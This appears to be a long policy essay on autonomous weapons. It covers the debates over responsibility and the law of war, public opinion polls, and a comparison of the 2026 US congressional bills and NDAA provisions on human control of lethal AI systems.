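In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) asked who would be to blame if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally be a war crime. Suppose the brigade's drone attacks soldiers who have just surrendered. Its programmers had warned that it might behave unpredictably. The commander sent it on a lawful mission and could not have foreseen the attack. Punishing the drone would be pointless. Sparrow thought that fighting a war justly requires someone to answer for each death, so using a weapon that leaves nobody to blame would be wrong.

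Other philosophers have tried to show that somebody is responsible. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders do have control over whether the weapon does harm. On the simplest version of this view, a commander who knows that a drone is unpredictable can choose not to launch it. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. Victims would then know who was responsible, but the military might use that person as a scapegoat, or the person might accept the blame without losing their job.

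Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that whether autonomous weapons distribute the risks of war fairly matters more than the question of responsibility. They think some of these weapons could distribute the risks fairly.

People often escape blame even when a human chose the target, which also weakens Sparrow's argument. In August 2021 the American military followed a car around Kabul for hours, decided that its driver was a terrorist, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon disciplined no one. Criminal law generally punishes people who meant to attack civilians or knowingly took an unacceptable risk, not people who made an honest mistake.

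Autonomy could still make it harder to hold people responsible, since everyone involved could blame the machine. The remedy is mostly regulation. Armies could name a commander who answers for each launch, keep records of what the weapon detected, and make it an offense to use a weapon in untested conditions. If testers can't predict what a weapon will do even in the conditions they tested, Sparrow's argument supports banning that weapon, whether it targets people or trucks.

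### Whether machines can obey the law of war

Distinction, the duty to attack only military targets, is difficult for a machine. The roboticist Noel Sharkey argued in 2012 that sensors could detect a human but could not reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, or from a soldier who was wounded or surrendering. He also argued that no definition of a civilian was precise enough to program, and that robots lacked the social understanding to recognize insurgents burying their dead or children forced to carry rifles.

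The law requires interpretation. According to Amanda Sharkey, the philosopher Peter Asaro cites as an example the ICRC's guidance on when civilians lose their protection. They lose it only if their actions do enough harm to military operations, cause that harm directly, and are meant to help one side against the other. Software would have to infer all this from what a person appears to be doing.

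Proportionality is even harder to judge. In Noel Sharkey's terms, a computer might solve the "easy" problem of choosing the bomb that would kill the fewest children at a school near the target. The "hard" problem is deciding whether the target is worth any attack near a school.

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, replies that soldiers are a poor standard of comparison, and calls the present toll on civilians "utterly and wholly unacceptable". He argues that soldiers shoot the wrong people because they are frightened, tired or angry, and that a robot could wait until it was sure because it has no life to protect. He has often cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. In IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, Arkin argues that there may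 be a moral duty to use robots if they could do better than soldiers.

Arkin would allow autonomous weapons only in limited circumstances, such as guarding the Korean demilitarized zone, countering snipers, clearing rooms and fighting high-intensity wars between states. Clearing rooms is a strange choice, since families and fighters may be in the same house. Arkin also favors a moratorium until researchers have answered the open questions, so he and many campaigners disagree more about whether a ban should be permanent than about what to do in the next few years.

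AI models can now often recognize a funeral in a photograph, which weakens part of Noel Sharkey's case. But a drone has to do this with a small processor and a moving camera, through smoke, and against an enemy trying to fool it. Heyns proposed a sensible test in which experts compare the results of human and machine targeting and try to tell which is which. The machine would have to match or beat people consistently, but it would not have to be perfect. No military is known to have published such a comparison, so Arkin's prediction remains unproven for attacks on people.

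A machine may not need to judge proportionality if a commander can do so before launch, which is easier at sea than over a town. The legal argument therefore mainly supports strict testing and limits on where and how long the weapons can operate. It also supports a ban on targeting people while machines cannot recognize surrender or injury, but that ban would lose its justification if they became able to.

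### Armed groups and attacks on civilians

Nearly 4,000 AI and robotics researchers signed a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They warned that these weapons could become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials. They expected terrorists, warlords and dictators to eventually buy the weapons on the black market.

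The hardware has since become much easier to get. Ukrainian military intelligence found a commercial Nvidia processor and a small Chinese-made computer in Russia's V2U drone. The Islamic State was already dropping grenades from hobby drones in Iraq in 2016. An armed group using such drones still needs a pilot for each one, but autonomy could remove that limit. A few people might launch hundreds of drones at anyone wearing a certain uniform or in a certain neighborhood. Misidentifying people is a serious software defect for an army that obeys the law, but not for a group that wants to kill at random.

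Governments could use autonomous weapons against their own people. Soldiers sometimes refuse orders to act against fellow citizens, as Major General Xu Qinxian did in 1989 when the Chinese leadership sent troops against protesters in Beijing. Other commanders obeyed, but a ruler with enough autonomous weapons would need fewer people to obey.

One objection to a ban is that terrorists don't sign treaties. A treaty also couldn't ban cameras, drones or image-recognition software, which have many peaceful uses. But it could make autonomous weapons harder for armed groups to get. These groups get many of their best weapons from governments, by gift, purchase or theft, and a homemade drone is likely to be less reliable than a factory-made one. The landmine treaty nearly ended the open trade in anti-personnel mines, although armed groups kept making their own.

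There is a good case for banning the production and sale of autonomous weapons that target people, and for controlling exports of the rest. Extending the ban to ship-defense guns would add little protection against terrorists. A ban under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) might not cover use against protesters, because the convention does not normally apply to riots and other unrest short of armed conflict. The drafters of a new protocol would have to include such situations explicitly.

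### Accidental escalation

Suppose two navies send armed uncrewed boats into the same disputed strait. One boat's software classifies a sharp turn as an attack and fires. The other side's boats fire back, and dozens of boats are firing before an officer on either side understands what happened. Each navy may have tested its own software thoroughly, but neither could test it against the other's, which is secret.

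Financial markets have had accidents of this kind. On May 6, 2010, automated trading helped send the Dow Jones index down almost 1,000 points, and much of the loss disappeared within half an hour. Exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but two navies have no shared authority that could halt their boats.

No real crisis is known to have escalated because opposing autonomous weapons reacted to each other, so the evidence is mostly indirect. In a war game that the RAND Corporation ran for a 2020 study, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. One game can show that this is possible, but not how often it would happen. In a real war, the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries misidentified a British and an American plane and shot them down, killing three airmen. If the planes had belonged to an enemy or a neutral country, that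 country might have retaliated.

Autonomous weapons could also make leaders more willing to start a war, because fewer of their own soldiers would die. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that studies suggest such an effect. According to Amanda Sharkey, the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini also argues that swarms might be able to destroy a country's nuclear weapons before it could use them, which would tempt both sides to strike first.

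On the other hand, countries forgive the loss of a machine more easily than the loss of a crew. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. People were flying that drone remotely, so the case is evidence about uncrewed weapons in general, not autonomous ones in particular. The worry that war is easier to start when a country's own soldiers are not at risk also applies to all uncrewed weapons, since remote control protects soldiers too.

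A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would do very little to prevent escalation, because the most dangerous encounters involve ships, aircraft and missiles. Escalation is probably the best argument for a wider ban. But a full ban would remove defenses that make a surprise missile attack less likely to succeed, which could make a crisis more dangerous. Narrower rules would keep autonomous weapons out of disputed areas in peacetime, require a way to recall them, and set up a hotline for accidents.

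### Rivals that would not comply

Opponents of a ban often argue that the countries most likely to misuse the weapons would be the least likely to obey it. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman wrote in 2012 that limits would attract superficial support from states that don't expect to fight, but would have little influence on those most likely to build the weapons.

The war in Ukraine has strengthened the argument against a ban. Jamming there gives a large advantage to any drone that can finish an attack without an operator. A country that obeyed a ban could face an enemy that had secretly switched on the banned autonomous mode.

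Governments have secretly violated other bans. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran a huge program to make them. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, yet its security does not seem to have suffered much, because it had other ways to deter an attack. A state can comply with a ban that others break without serious harm to its security if the weapon isn't essential to it.

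Missile defense is essential, so this argument is nearly decisive against a full ban. It is weaker against a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. An army could still use autonomous weapons against tanks, artillery and radars, and it could attack infantry with piloted drones. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones controlled through long fiber-optic cables, which radio jamming cannot affect. These are clumsier than a drone that finds targets by itself, so the army would lose some capability, but it would not be defenseless. The argument hardly applies to rules on testing and reliability, since armies benefit from weapons that attack what their commanders intended.

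Treaty drafters can also protect states from having to give up a weapon alone by delaying a ban until certain named countries join. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has a condition like this, and it has still not entered into force.

### What surveys of the public show

Campaigners cite opinion polls partly because of the Martens clause, a long-standing provision of the law of war that protects people under the "dictates of public conscience" when no treaty covers their case. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon illegal by itself.

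The widest survey is Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned. Ipsos asked 20,505 people in 28 countries how they felt about using weapons in war that select and attack targets "without human intervention". On average, 61% were opposed and 21% in favor. India was the only country with a majority in favor. Of those opposed, 66% said the weapons cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 42% worried about technical failures.

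Fewer pollsters have asked about a treaty. In an October 2019 poll for the same campaign, YouGov asked people in ten European countries whether their government should "work towards an international ban". Only 13% said no, according to Swissinfo's *Poll*.

Americans strongly favor human control when the question is simple. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) of 1,976 adults, conducted on February 25 during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 79% thought a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Only 21% wanted the country to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, but another 49% wanted it to research them without deploying them. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) of 2,200 adults in March, nearly three-quarters supported requiring a human operator's approval before an AI-powered system "can take a life". The questions did not mention missile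 defense, where waiting for approval could get a ship's crew killed.

More Americans support developing autonomous weapons if other countries develop them first. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, as Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports. Respondents opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons by 48% to 39%. If other countries developed them first, 53% were in favor and 32% against, according to Vigers and Lall in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*.

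Accuracy can strongly affect public support for autonomous weapons. *Algorithmic Aversion?* describes a June 2022 experiment in which 999 Americans read about a UN-backed force planning to strike a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village, then chose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. Only 7% picked the autonomous drone when the researchers gave no information about errors. The odds of picking it doubled when people learned that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and rose another tenfold when the autonomous drone was modestly more accurate. Telling people that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference, and concern about dignity had only a limited connection with their choices. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues found that people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China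 responded similarly to targeting risks.

In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter criticized an earlier experiment of this type by Michael Horowitz. Carpenter argued that scenarios about military usefulness push people to set morality aside, so such experiments measure when people will abandon their principles. That is a fair objection to using them as a test of conscience, but voters and soldiers will also meet these weapons in particular situations, and a ban has to hold up in those situations. Horowitz's more recent work with Sarah Maxey separates people who object on principle from those whose opposition depends on results, such as how well the weapons protect civilians.

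Wording may explain some of the remaining differences. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI. A "defense system" that automatically finds and destroys "enemy units" without human intervention was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in Britain. The description presents the system as defensive and does not mention killing, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have provoked more principled opposition.

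## What the bills in Congress would write into law

Most Americans want a person to approve any deadly attack by an AI-powered system, but none of the main bills before Congress in 2026 would require this for every weapon. Most of the bills repeat the Pentagon's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and add reviews, reports and deadlines. One bill would ban most autonomous weapons and let Congress approve exceptions by name.

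Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on March 17. Four more bills by Democratic senators followed in the first eight days of June:

- Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*.
- Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, working with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia.
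- Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act.
- Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*.

In the House, Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, proposed a short *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would add section 130j to title 10, the part of federal law that governs the military.

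The table compares five of these proposals. Kelly's bill matters mostly for what it contributed to the yearly defense policy act, the NDAA.

| | Slotkin | Schiff | Gillibrand | Coons-Reed | Barrett |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Autonomous weapons that use AI | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to propose or attack targets | All autonomous weapons, plus a certification duty for semi-autonomous ones | Autonomous weapons and "artificial intelligence capabilities" | Autonomous weapons that use AI for "offensive lethal force" |
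| Human act required | Appropriate judgment and supervision | A designated commander's judgment and control over each attack or class of attacks | For most weapons, an operator selects the target or target group | Appropriate judgment and consistent monitoring | Appropriate judgment |
| Exemptions | None listed | Much like the directive's, but narrower near civilians | Supervised defense of crewed bases and platforms, stopping surface-to-air missiles, non-lethal jamming | Supervised defense, and some weapons that nobody monitors | Defensive force |
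| Waiver | By the secretary alone, for a year at a time | None | None, but Congress can approve a weapon | Updated legal review only | None |
| Testing | As in the 2023 directive, with a comparison to human operators before a waiver | Realistic tests with civilians present, and cyber tests every quarter | Realistic tests before the secretary certifies a weapon | Realistic tests under the Pentagon's operational test director | No rule of its own |
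| Reports to Congress | Within 5 days of a waiver | Twice a year | 30 days before fielding an excepted weapon | Yearly until January 2037 | None |
| Expiry | Each waiver lapses after a year | None | Each approval by Congress lapses after three years | Each verification lapses after three years | None |

### What a person would have to do

Senator Slotkin's bill would forbid the use of AI in lethal attacks by autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". It does not require human authorization, although the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026), in *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force*, promised to stop the Defense Department "from firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization".

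Directive 3000.09 already requires human judgment, and a commander can exercise all of it before launch. Slotkin's bill adds a requirement for supervision but does not define the term. It could mean that someone has to watch the weapon until it strikes, but the Pentagon could also interpret it to mean that an officer oversees the unit that launched the weapon.

The bill also requires all other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to follow the directive "dated January 25, 2023", and this requirement may matter more. If the Pentagon loosened the directive in the rewrite that President Trump ordered in June, those uses would still have to meet the old version. Barrett's amendment, by contrast, takes its definition of an autonomous weapon from the directive "or any successor regulation", so the Pentagon could change which weapons the amendment covers by revising that definition.

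Barrett's amendment also leaves "offensive" undefined, so officials could argue that a drone hunting tanks near an American position is defensive. The amendment's first line refers to an exception in subsection (b), but subsection (b) contains only the definition. A drafter probably deleted the exception and left the reference to it.

Kelly's bill defines "ultimate human responsibility" in terms of "the ability of a human", so it concerns what a person could do. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe the aim as ensuring that humans retain authority over lethal force, but a commander can have that authority and never use it. The bill does settle a smaller point, because it defines an autonomous weapon by the absence of a "human operator", restoring the word "human", which the Pentagon dropped in 2023.

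Schiff's bill is more demanding. For each attack or class of attacks, the department would have to name a "designated commander" who is legally responsible for it, however much the AI contributed. That officer must exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". This would fill part of the responsibility gap that worries Robert Sparrow, though the bill's choice of officer is odd. It defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, so a captain who could see a drone's video would not qualify. For a drone in a brigade, the designated commander could be a four-star general on another continent, who would in practice have to approve whole classes of attacks in advance.

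Coons and Reed try to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which neither version of the directive does. Their bill puts an autonomous weapon in Level 1 if a malfunction would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and in Level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high. Both levels describe danger rather than human judgment. The bill also attaches no separate duties to the two levels for weapons, so a commander who knew that a drone was Level 2 would still not know how closely to watch it.

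Their bill requires personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons that use AI, and to be able to disengage or deactivate any that behave in unintended or illegal ways. This goes beyond the directive, which requires the ability to stop an ongoing attack only for supervised weapons.

Gillibrand's bill gets closest to what the public told pollsters it wanted. The department could not "develop, procure, field, or employ" an autonomous weapon outside a short list of exceptions. That would leave mostly semi-autonomous weapons, which require an operator to select the target or the specific group of targets. An operator who selected one tank formation might still approve several attacks at once.

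### Exemptions and loopholes

All the senators who listed exemptions protected the guns that defend ships against missiles. They disagreed about how far beyond those guns to go.

Gillibrand's bill would allow supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and vehicles with people in them, within a set area and for a set period. It leaves out the directive's exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. That would close the loophole that Zachary Kallenborn illustrates with a robotic dog carrying an autonomous cannon.

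Schiff's bill keeps that exemption from the advance review. It removes the exemption for weapons that defend crewed bases and platforms when those weapons would fire over densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. The Pentagon would then have to certify that the weapon can tell military targets from civilians in cluttered surroundings. That requirement does not cover weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, so the military could send the robotic dog and its cannon into a town without senior approval.

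The Coons-Reed bill has the widest exemption, covering a weapon that no operator continuously monitors, provided three conditions are met. The secretary must have completed the bill's review of the weapon and found it safer and more reliable for its intended use than approved alternatives with continuous supervision. The secretary must also tell the congressional defense committees how the military intends to use the weapon, and 30 days must pass without an objection from any of those committees.

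This exemption is reasonable in principle, since a well-tested machine might make fewer mistakes than a tired operator, but its drafting has two problems. First, the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot veto executive decisions without passing a law, so an administration might ignore a committee's objection. Second, the bill requires testing only for systems covered by its general policy, which does not cover exempt weapons. Read literally, the bill would stop requiring continued tests of a weapon that nobody watches once that weapon qualified for the exemption.

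The same bill lets one under secretary temporarily waive an updated legal review "for longer than one year" during a real conflict or for a compelling national interest. As written, the waiver has no maximum length, though the drafters probably meant "no longer than one year".

Some of the stricter rules would be hard to carry out. Gillibrand's ban makes an exception for semi-autonomous weapons, which her bill defines to include "fire and forget" missiles, but every excepted weapon needs the secretary's certification. The Air Force would apparently need that certification to keep using the AIM-120 air-to-air missile, and the bill sets no grace period for weapons already in service.

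Schiff does provide one. His rules would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the secretary would then have another 180 days to review every covered weapon in use. The department would have to "immediately cease all use" of any weapon the secretary could not vouch for. Yet the bill also requires reports that justify the "continued fielding" of weapons that do not comply, and a military lawyer in wartime would surely prefer that provision.

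### The brigade's drone under four bills

The bills differ most clearly over the brigade's loitering munition, which hunts armored vehicles by itself and now needs two rounds of senior approval.

Slotkin's bill would keep those approvals. An operator could easily supervise the drone while the radio link worked, by watching the video and aborting a dive if necessary. Once an enemy jammed the link, nobody could supervise the drone, and the army might need a waiver to keep using it. Only the secretary of defense could sign the waiver, which would last up to a year. The secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver, and that the drone departs from its commander's intent no more often than trained operators do in equivalent work under equivalent conditions.

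That is a good test, close to the one Christof Heyns proposed, but strangely, a drone would have to match human operators only if it needs an exception to the ordinary rules. The department would also have to work out what "equivalent conditions" means under jamming, when a human pilot with a radio-controlled drone may be unable to attack at all.

Schiff's bill would bar an uncrewed weapon that loses communications, as it might under jamming, from selecting and engaging targets that "have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". If "targets" means individual vehicles, the drone must stop looking for new ones when its link fails, which removes the main military reason for building it. But the provision also mentions "general classes" of targets, so the army could argue that an operator selected the class "armored vehicles" before launch and that the drone may therefore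 keep searching. The bill needs to specify which reading is right.

Gillibrand's bill would block the project at the start. The secretary could ask Congress for permission, with a classified annex explaining why a semi-autonomous weapon could not do the job and how the military would prevent unintended escalation. The drone could enter service only if a joint resolution naming it and its mission became law. A committee could hold the request for no more than 20 days, and the Senate could debate it for no more than 10 hours, but the bill does not force a vote in the House. Permission would lapse after three years, and to renew it the secretary would have to certify that the drone had stayed within its approved limits.

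Under the Coons-Reed bill, the drone would need approval from the under secretary for research and engineering before anyone built a prototype, and again before troops received it. The brigade would have to monitor it consistently. If jamming made that impossible, the secretary could try to use the exemption for unmonitored weapons, provided the drone proved safer and more reliable than a supervised one. It might meet that standard on open steppe, but the finding would be much harder to defend in a town, with buses and ambulances on the same streets.

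Gillibrand's bill, like the directive, classifies weapons by intended use, so the brigade could avoid her ban by ordering operators to approve each attack. Schiff's bill exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from review only if it is "without capability to function as an autonomous weapon system". It would therefore require review of a drone that could be made autonomous by changing one software setting. The Geneva definition also covers such a drone.

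### Who approves, tests and records failures

Schiff's bill would write into law the directive's rule that three senior officials must approve a weapon at each stage. Coons and Reed's bill would leave the decision to the under secretary for research and engineering, who would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding a weapon. Under their bill, the under secretary for policy, whose office wrote the 2023 directive, would lose the power to refuse approval.

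The Coons-Reed review would be stricter in other ways. It would start before prototyping, while the directive doesn't require a review of prototypes until the military wants to use them. An approval would expire after three years, and weapons the directive had exempted would need a review unless the bill exempted them too. Whether these rules would lead to more restraint depends heavily on one official. In 2026 that official was Emil Michael, who had led the talks with Anthropic.

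On testing, the bills mostly repeat the directive's standards, which contain no numbers. Schiff's bill adds a useful requirement that tests include a realistic civilian presence. Under the bill, testing "may" also cover whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject the machine's recommendations, so the department could skip the tests that bear most directly on human control.

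Schiff's bill and the Coons-Reed bill both rely on the director of operational test and evaluation, the Pentagon official who independently checks whether weapons work. Arms Control Today pointed out that the administration's budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds. Either bill could therefore give the office more work without the staff to do it.

Schiff would also have this office keep a central record of operational incidents, weapon failures and unintended behavior. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the NDAA has a similar provision that also covers near misses, which are worth recording because they are more common than disasters. If a drone almost dives on a bus during an exercise in Nevada, a unit in another service that uses the same recognition software needs to know. The directive now requires each service to monitor its own weapons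 but creates no shared record.

The repository would work only if units reported honestly, and officers have little reason to disclose failures in a weapon they want to keep. Schiff's bill would protect whistleblowers and require twice-yearly reports to Congress that list critical incidents, including those that killed or injured civilians.

Gillibrand's bill would require earlier reports of failures from the companies that supply the AI. A supplier of a frontier model would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights or tampered training data, and seven days to report concerning behavior it had not previously disclosed, such as deception or unauthorized autonomous action. The department would then have a week to notify the armed services committees.

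### Two versions of the defense policy act

Stand-alone bills like these seldom pass, but the NDAA passes nearly every year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) describe it in *The NDAA* as one of Congress's few "must-pass" bills. Much of the fight was therefore over what went into the fiscal 2027 act.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10. Its Republican majority accepted language on autonomous weapons that largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and takes substantial portions from Kelly's, according to Arms Control Today. Reed's position as the committee's senior Democrat helped.

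The committee's text would require people to exercise appropriate levels of judgment, and weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It then gives this some content. Systems must:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include ways to intervene or end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that permit manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
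- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

This is a real change from the directive. The records would also help investigators find out whether a person or a machine had picked a target. The change's effect depends on whether the final wording keeps an exemption like the one for unmonitored weapons in the Coons-Reed bill.

The committee's draft treats human judgment as a condition for using many more autonomous weapons. It urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and recommends a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. According to Breaking Defense (2026), it also directs the department to deploy agentic AI "at scale and speed". But it would keep AI out of the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

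The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May, would instead direct the Pentagon to update its own policies, including Directive 3000.09. The new policies would have to include "risk-informed" requirements for approval, testing, human involvement and audits. The committee's summary of this section does not specify what the human involvement has to be. A separate section would create a program to report and track AI incidents across the department, from development to operation, which is broader than a repository for weapons alone.

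The House approach would leave most of the substance to Secretary Pete Hegseth. In his January strategy memorandum, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, he maintains that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A department with that outlook could obey an instruction to write rules on human involvement and still write weak ones. The Senate text would at least give Congress a standard for judging them.

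Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, interprets both the House and Senate versions as an effort by lawmakers to check the Pentagon's power over policy, after a year of public disputes that included the war with Iran. The Senate version limits the Pentagon more firmly on autonomous weapons, but the House version is broader because it also covers the software that proposes targets.

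### Whether to cover targeting and planning software

Directive 3000.09 has no special rules for decision-support systems such as Maven. The House provision would require policies for AI that supports or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force. It lists operational planning, target development, engagement recommendations and "weaponeering", which means choosing which munition to use on a target.

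In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said planners in the Iran war asked AI to work out what to attack and with which weapons, and then to build the plans. He called this a "big change" from asking AI only how to strike a known target. A traditional planning staff has people with different expertise who catch each other's errors. AI may weigh the same factors, but Clark considers it almost impossible to understand how it reached its decision.

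Another reason to cover the software is that strict rules for weapons alone would encourage armies to have machines choose targets at an earlier step. An army that could not field a drone that picks its own targets could have software pick hundreds of targets, with an officer approving each in a few seconds. None of the weapon rules would apply, but the result for the people on the list might be much the same.

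The main objections are that the review would cover too much and take too long. A weather forecast or a fuel estimate can materially influence an attack, but a review designed for missiles would be absurd for either. Suppliers also replace AI models every few months, so a slow approval process could leave planners with outdated tools that make more mistakes. Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told the magazine that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". But he worried that officials would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the technology improved.

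The Senate bills handle this unevenly, and Gillibrand's is the clearest. It treats AI that supports lethal targeting, including target recommendations, as a "high-consequence" use. An official at or above the under secretary level would have to approve it after testing and legal review, and an identifiable person would need the "practical ability" to override it. The secretary would notify the armed services committees 15 days before first deploying each category of such AI, or within 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances. Notifying Congress by category should avoid new paperwork every time a supplier updates a model.

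Schiff's bill covers AI that generates, prioritizes or recommends targets only when that AI is part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. It exempts autonomous systems that are not weapons and systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets, so its main rules probably would not apply to Maven.

The Coons-Reed bill is unclear about whether it covers targeting software. It requires reviews of every "artificial intelligence capability", a term it does not define, but exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". A targeting program could fit both descriptions. Some of the review criteria, such as whether a system completes its attacks within a set time and area, also make little sense for software that does not carry out attacks. Slotkin's and Barrett's proposals on lethal force cover only weapons.

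A House bill of July 2026 would reportedly go further than any of these by requiring people, for five years, to confirm AI-proposed targets without using AI. That would give the officer a real second source of information, but it would take away much of the speed that made the software worth buying.

Congress has already passed limited legislation in this area. The fiscal 2026 act requires the department to build a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. But a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it a year. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the most powerful systems, in highly consequential uses, might have only a few users. A system used only by a small targeting cell would be an example.

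The best rule would probably cover only software that names a target or recommends an attack. Its output can lead directly to a death, and testers can measure how often it is wrong. The House wording on "operational planning" covers much more than that, and the department would have to narrow it to make it workable.

### The December compromise

The House passed its version of the NDAA on July 22. On July 23, senators withdrew a motion to take up the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft (BillTrack50, 2026), and the full Senate never passed it. Negotiators therefore combined the House bill with the committee's draft. Reed and the committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, released the result on December 8 (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026).

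The compromise is the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Several of its early sections concern acquiring and using autonomous systems, including standards for autonomous defenses against small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, and a plan for reconnaissance units built around drones. The section on a central list of test sites and regional test hubs began in the House subcommittee's draft.

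The committee's announcement does not mention autonomous weapons, so it does not show whether the negotiators kept the Senate's rules on human judgment, the House's order to revise the directive, or the incident repository. Neither of the two June proposals is a safe guide to the final text. Negotiators often keep a provision's heading but weaken its requirements, so the wording on supervision and exemptions will matter more than whether the text includes a section on autonomous weapons.

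The compromise still needed a vote in each chamber and the president's signature when the committee released it. The separate bills lapse if they aren't enacted before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

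## Military policies that Congress has put into statute before

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for a statute in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), partly because Directive 3000.09 "can be rewritten anytime, with no vote in Congress". Congress has written limits on the military into law before. Some have outlasted several presidents, but one expired, and a president lawfully set another aside to arm an ally.

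The table lists the main statutes on nuclear launch, interrogation, landmines and cluster munitions. In each area the executive also had its own policy, which it could change without Congress.

| Statute | What it requires | How precise it is | Who can waive it | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and nuclear weapons (2024) | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out a president's decision | Vague, with no forbidden act | No waiver, and little need for one | Since December 2024 |
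| Military interrogation (2005) | Only methods that the Army's manual lists | An exact list, which the Army could rewrite | Nobody | Since December 2005 |
| Interrogation by nearly all agencies (2015) | Only methods that the Army's manual lists | An exact list, with limits on rewriting it | Nobody | Since November 2015 |
| Landmine exports (1992) | No sale or transfer of anti-personnel mines | Exact | Nobody | Until October 2014, through repeated extensions |
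| Cluster munition exports (2007) | No more than 1% of bomblets left unexploded, and a promise about targets | A number | The president, under a separate law on foreign aid | Congress has renewed it repeatedly in spending acts |

### Nuclear launch

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" makes this a broad promise. If software warned a president of an incoming attack and no person checked the warning, that would probably break the promise, even if people turned the launch keys. The review does not explain what the person in the loop has to do. It has no waiver and doesn't need one, because a later administration can adopt a different policy.

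In April 2023, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced a bill to put a similar rule into law. It would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapon without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or select targets for a nuclear launch. The bill defined that control as a person's control over the choice of targets and over the time, place and manner of use. This definition goes further than anything diplomats in Geneva have agreed on, but it leaves "control" itself undefined. The bill never got out of committee in either chamber and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, though some websites wrongly report that it passed.

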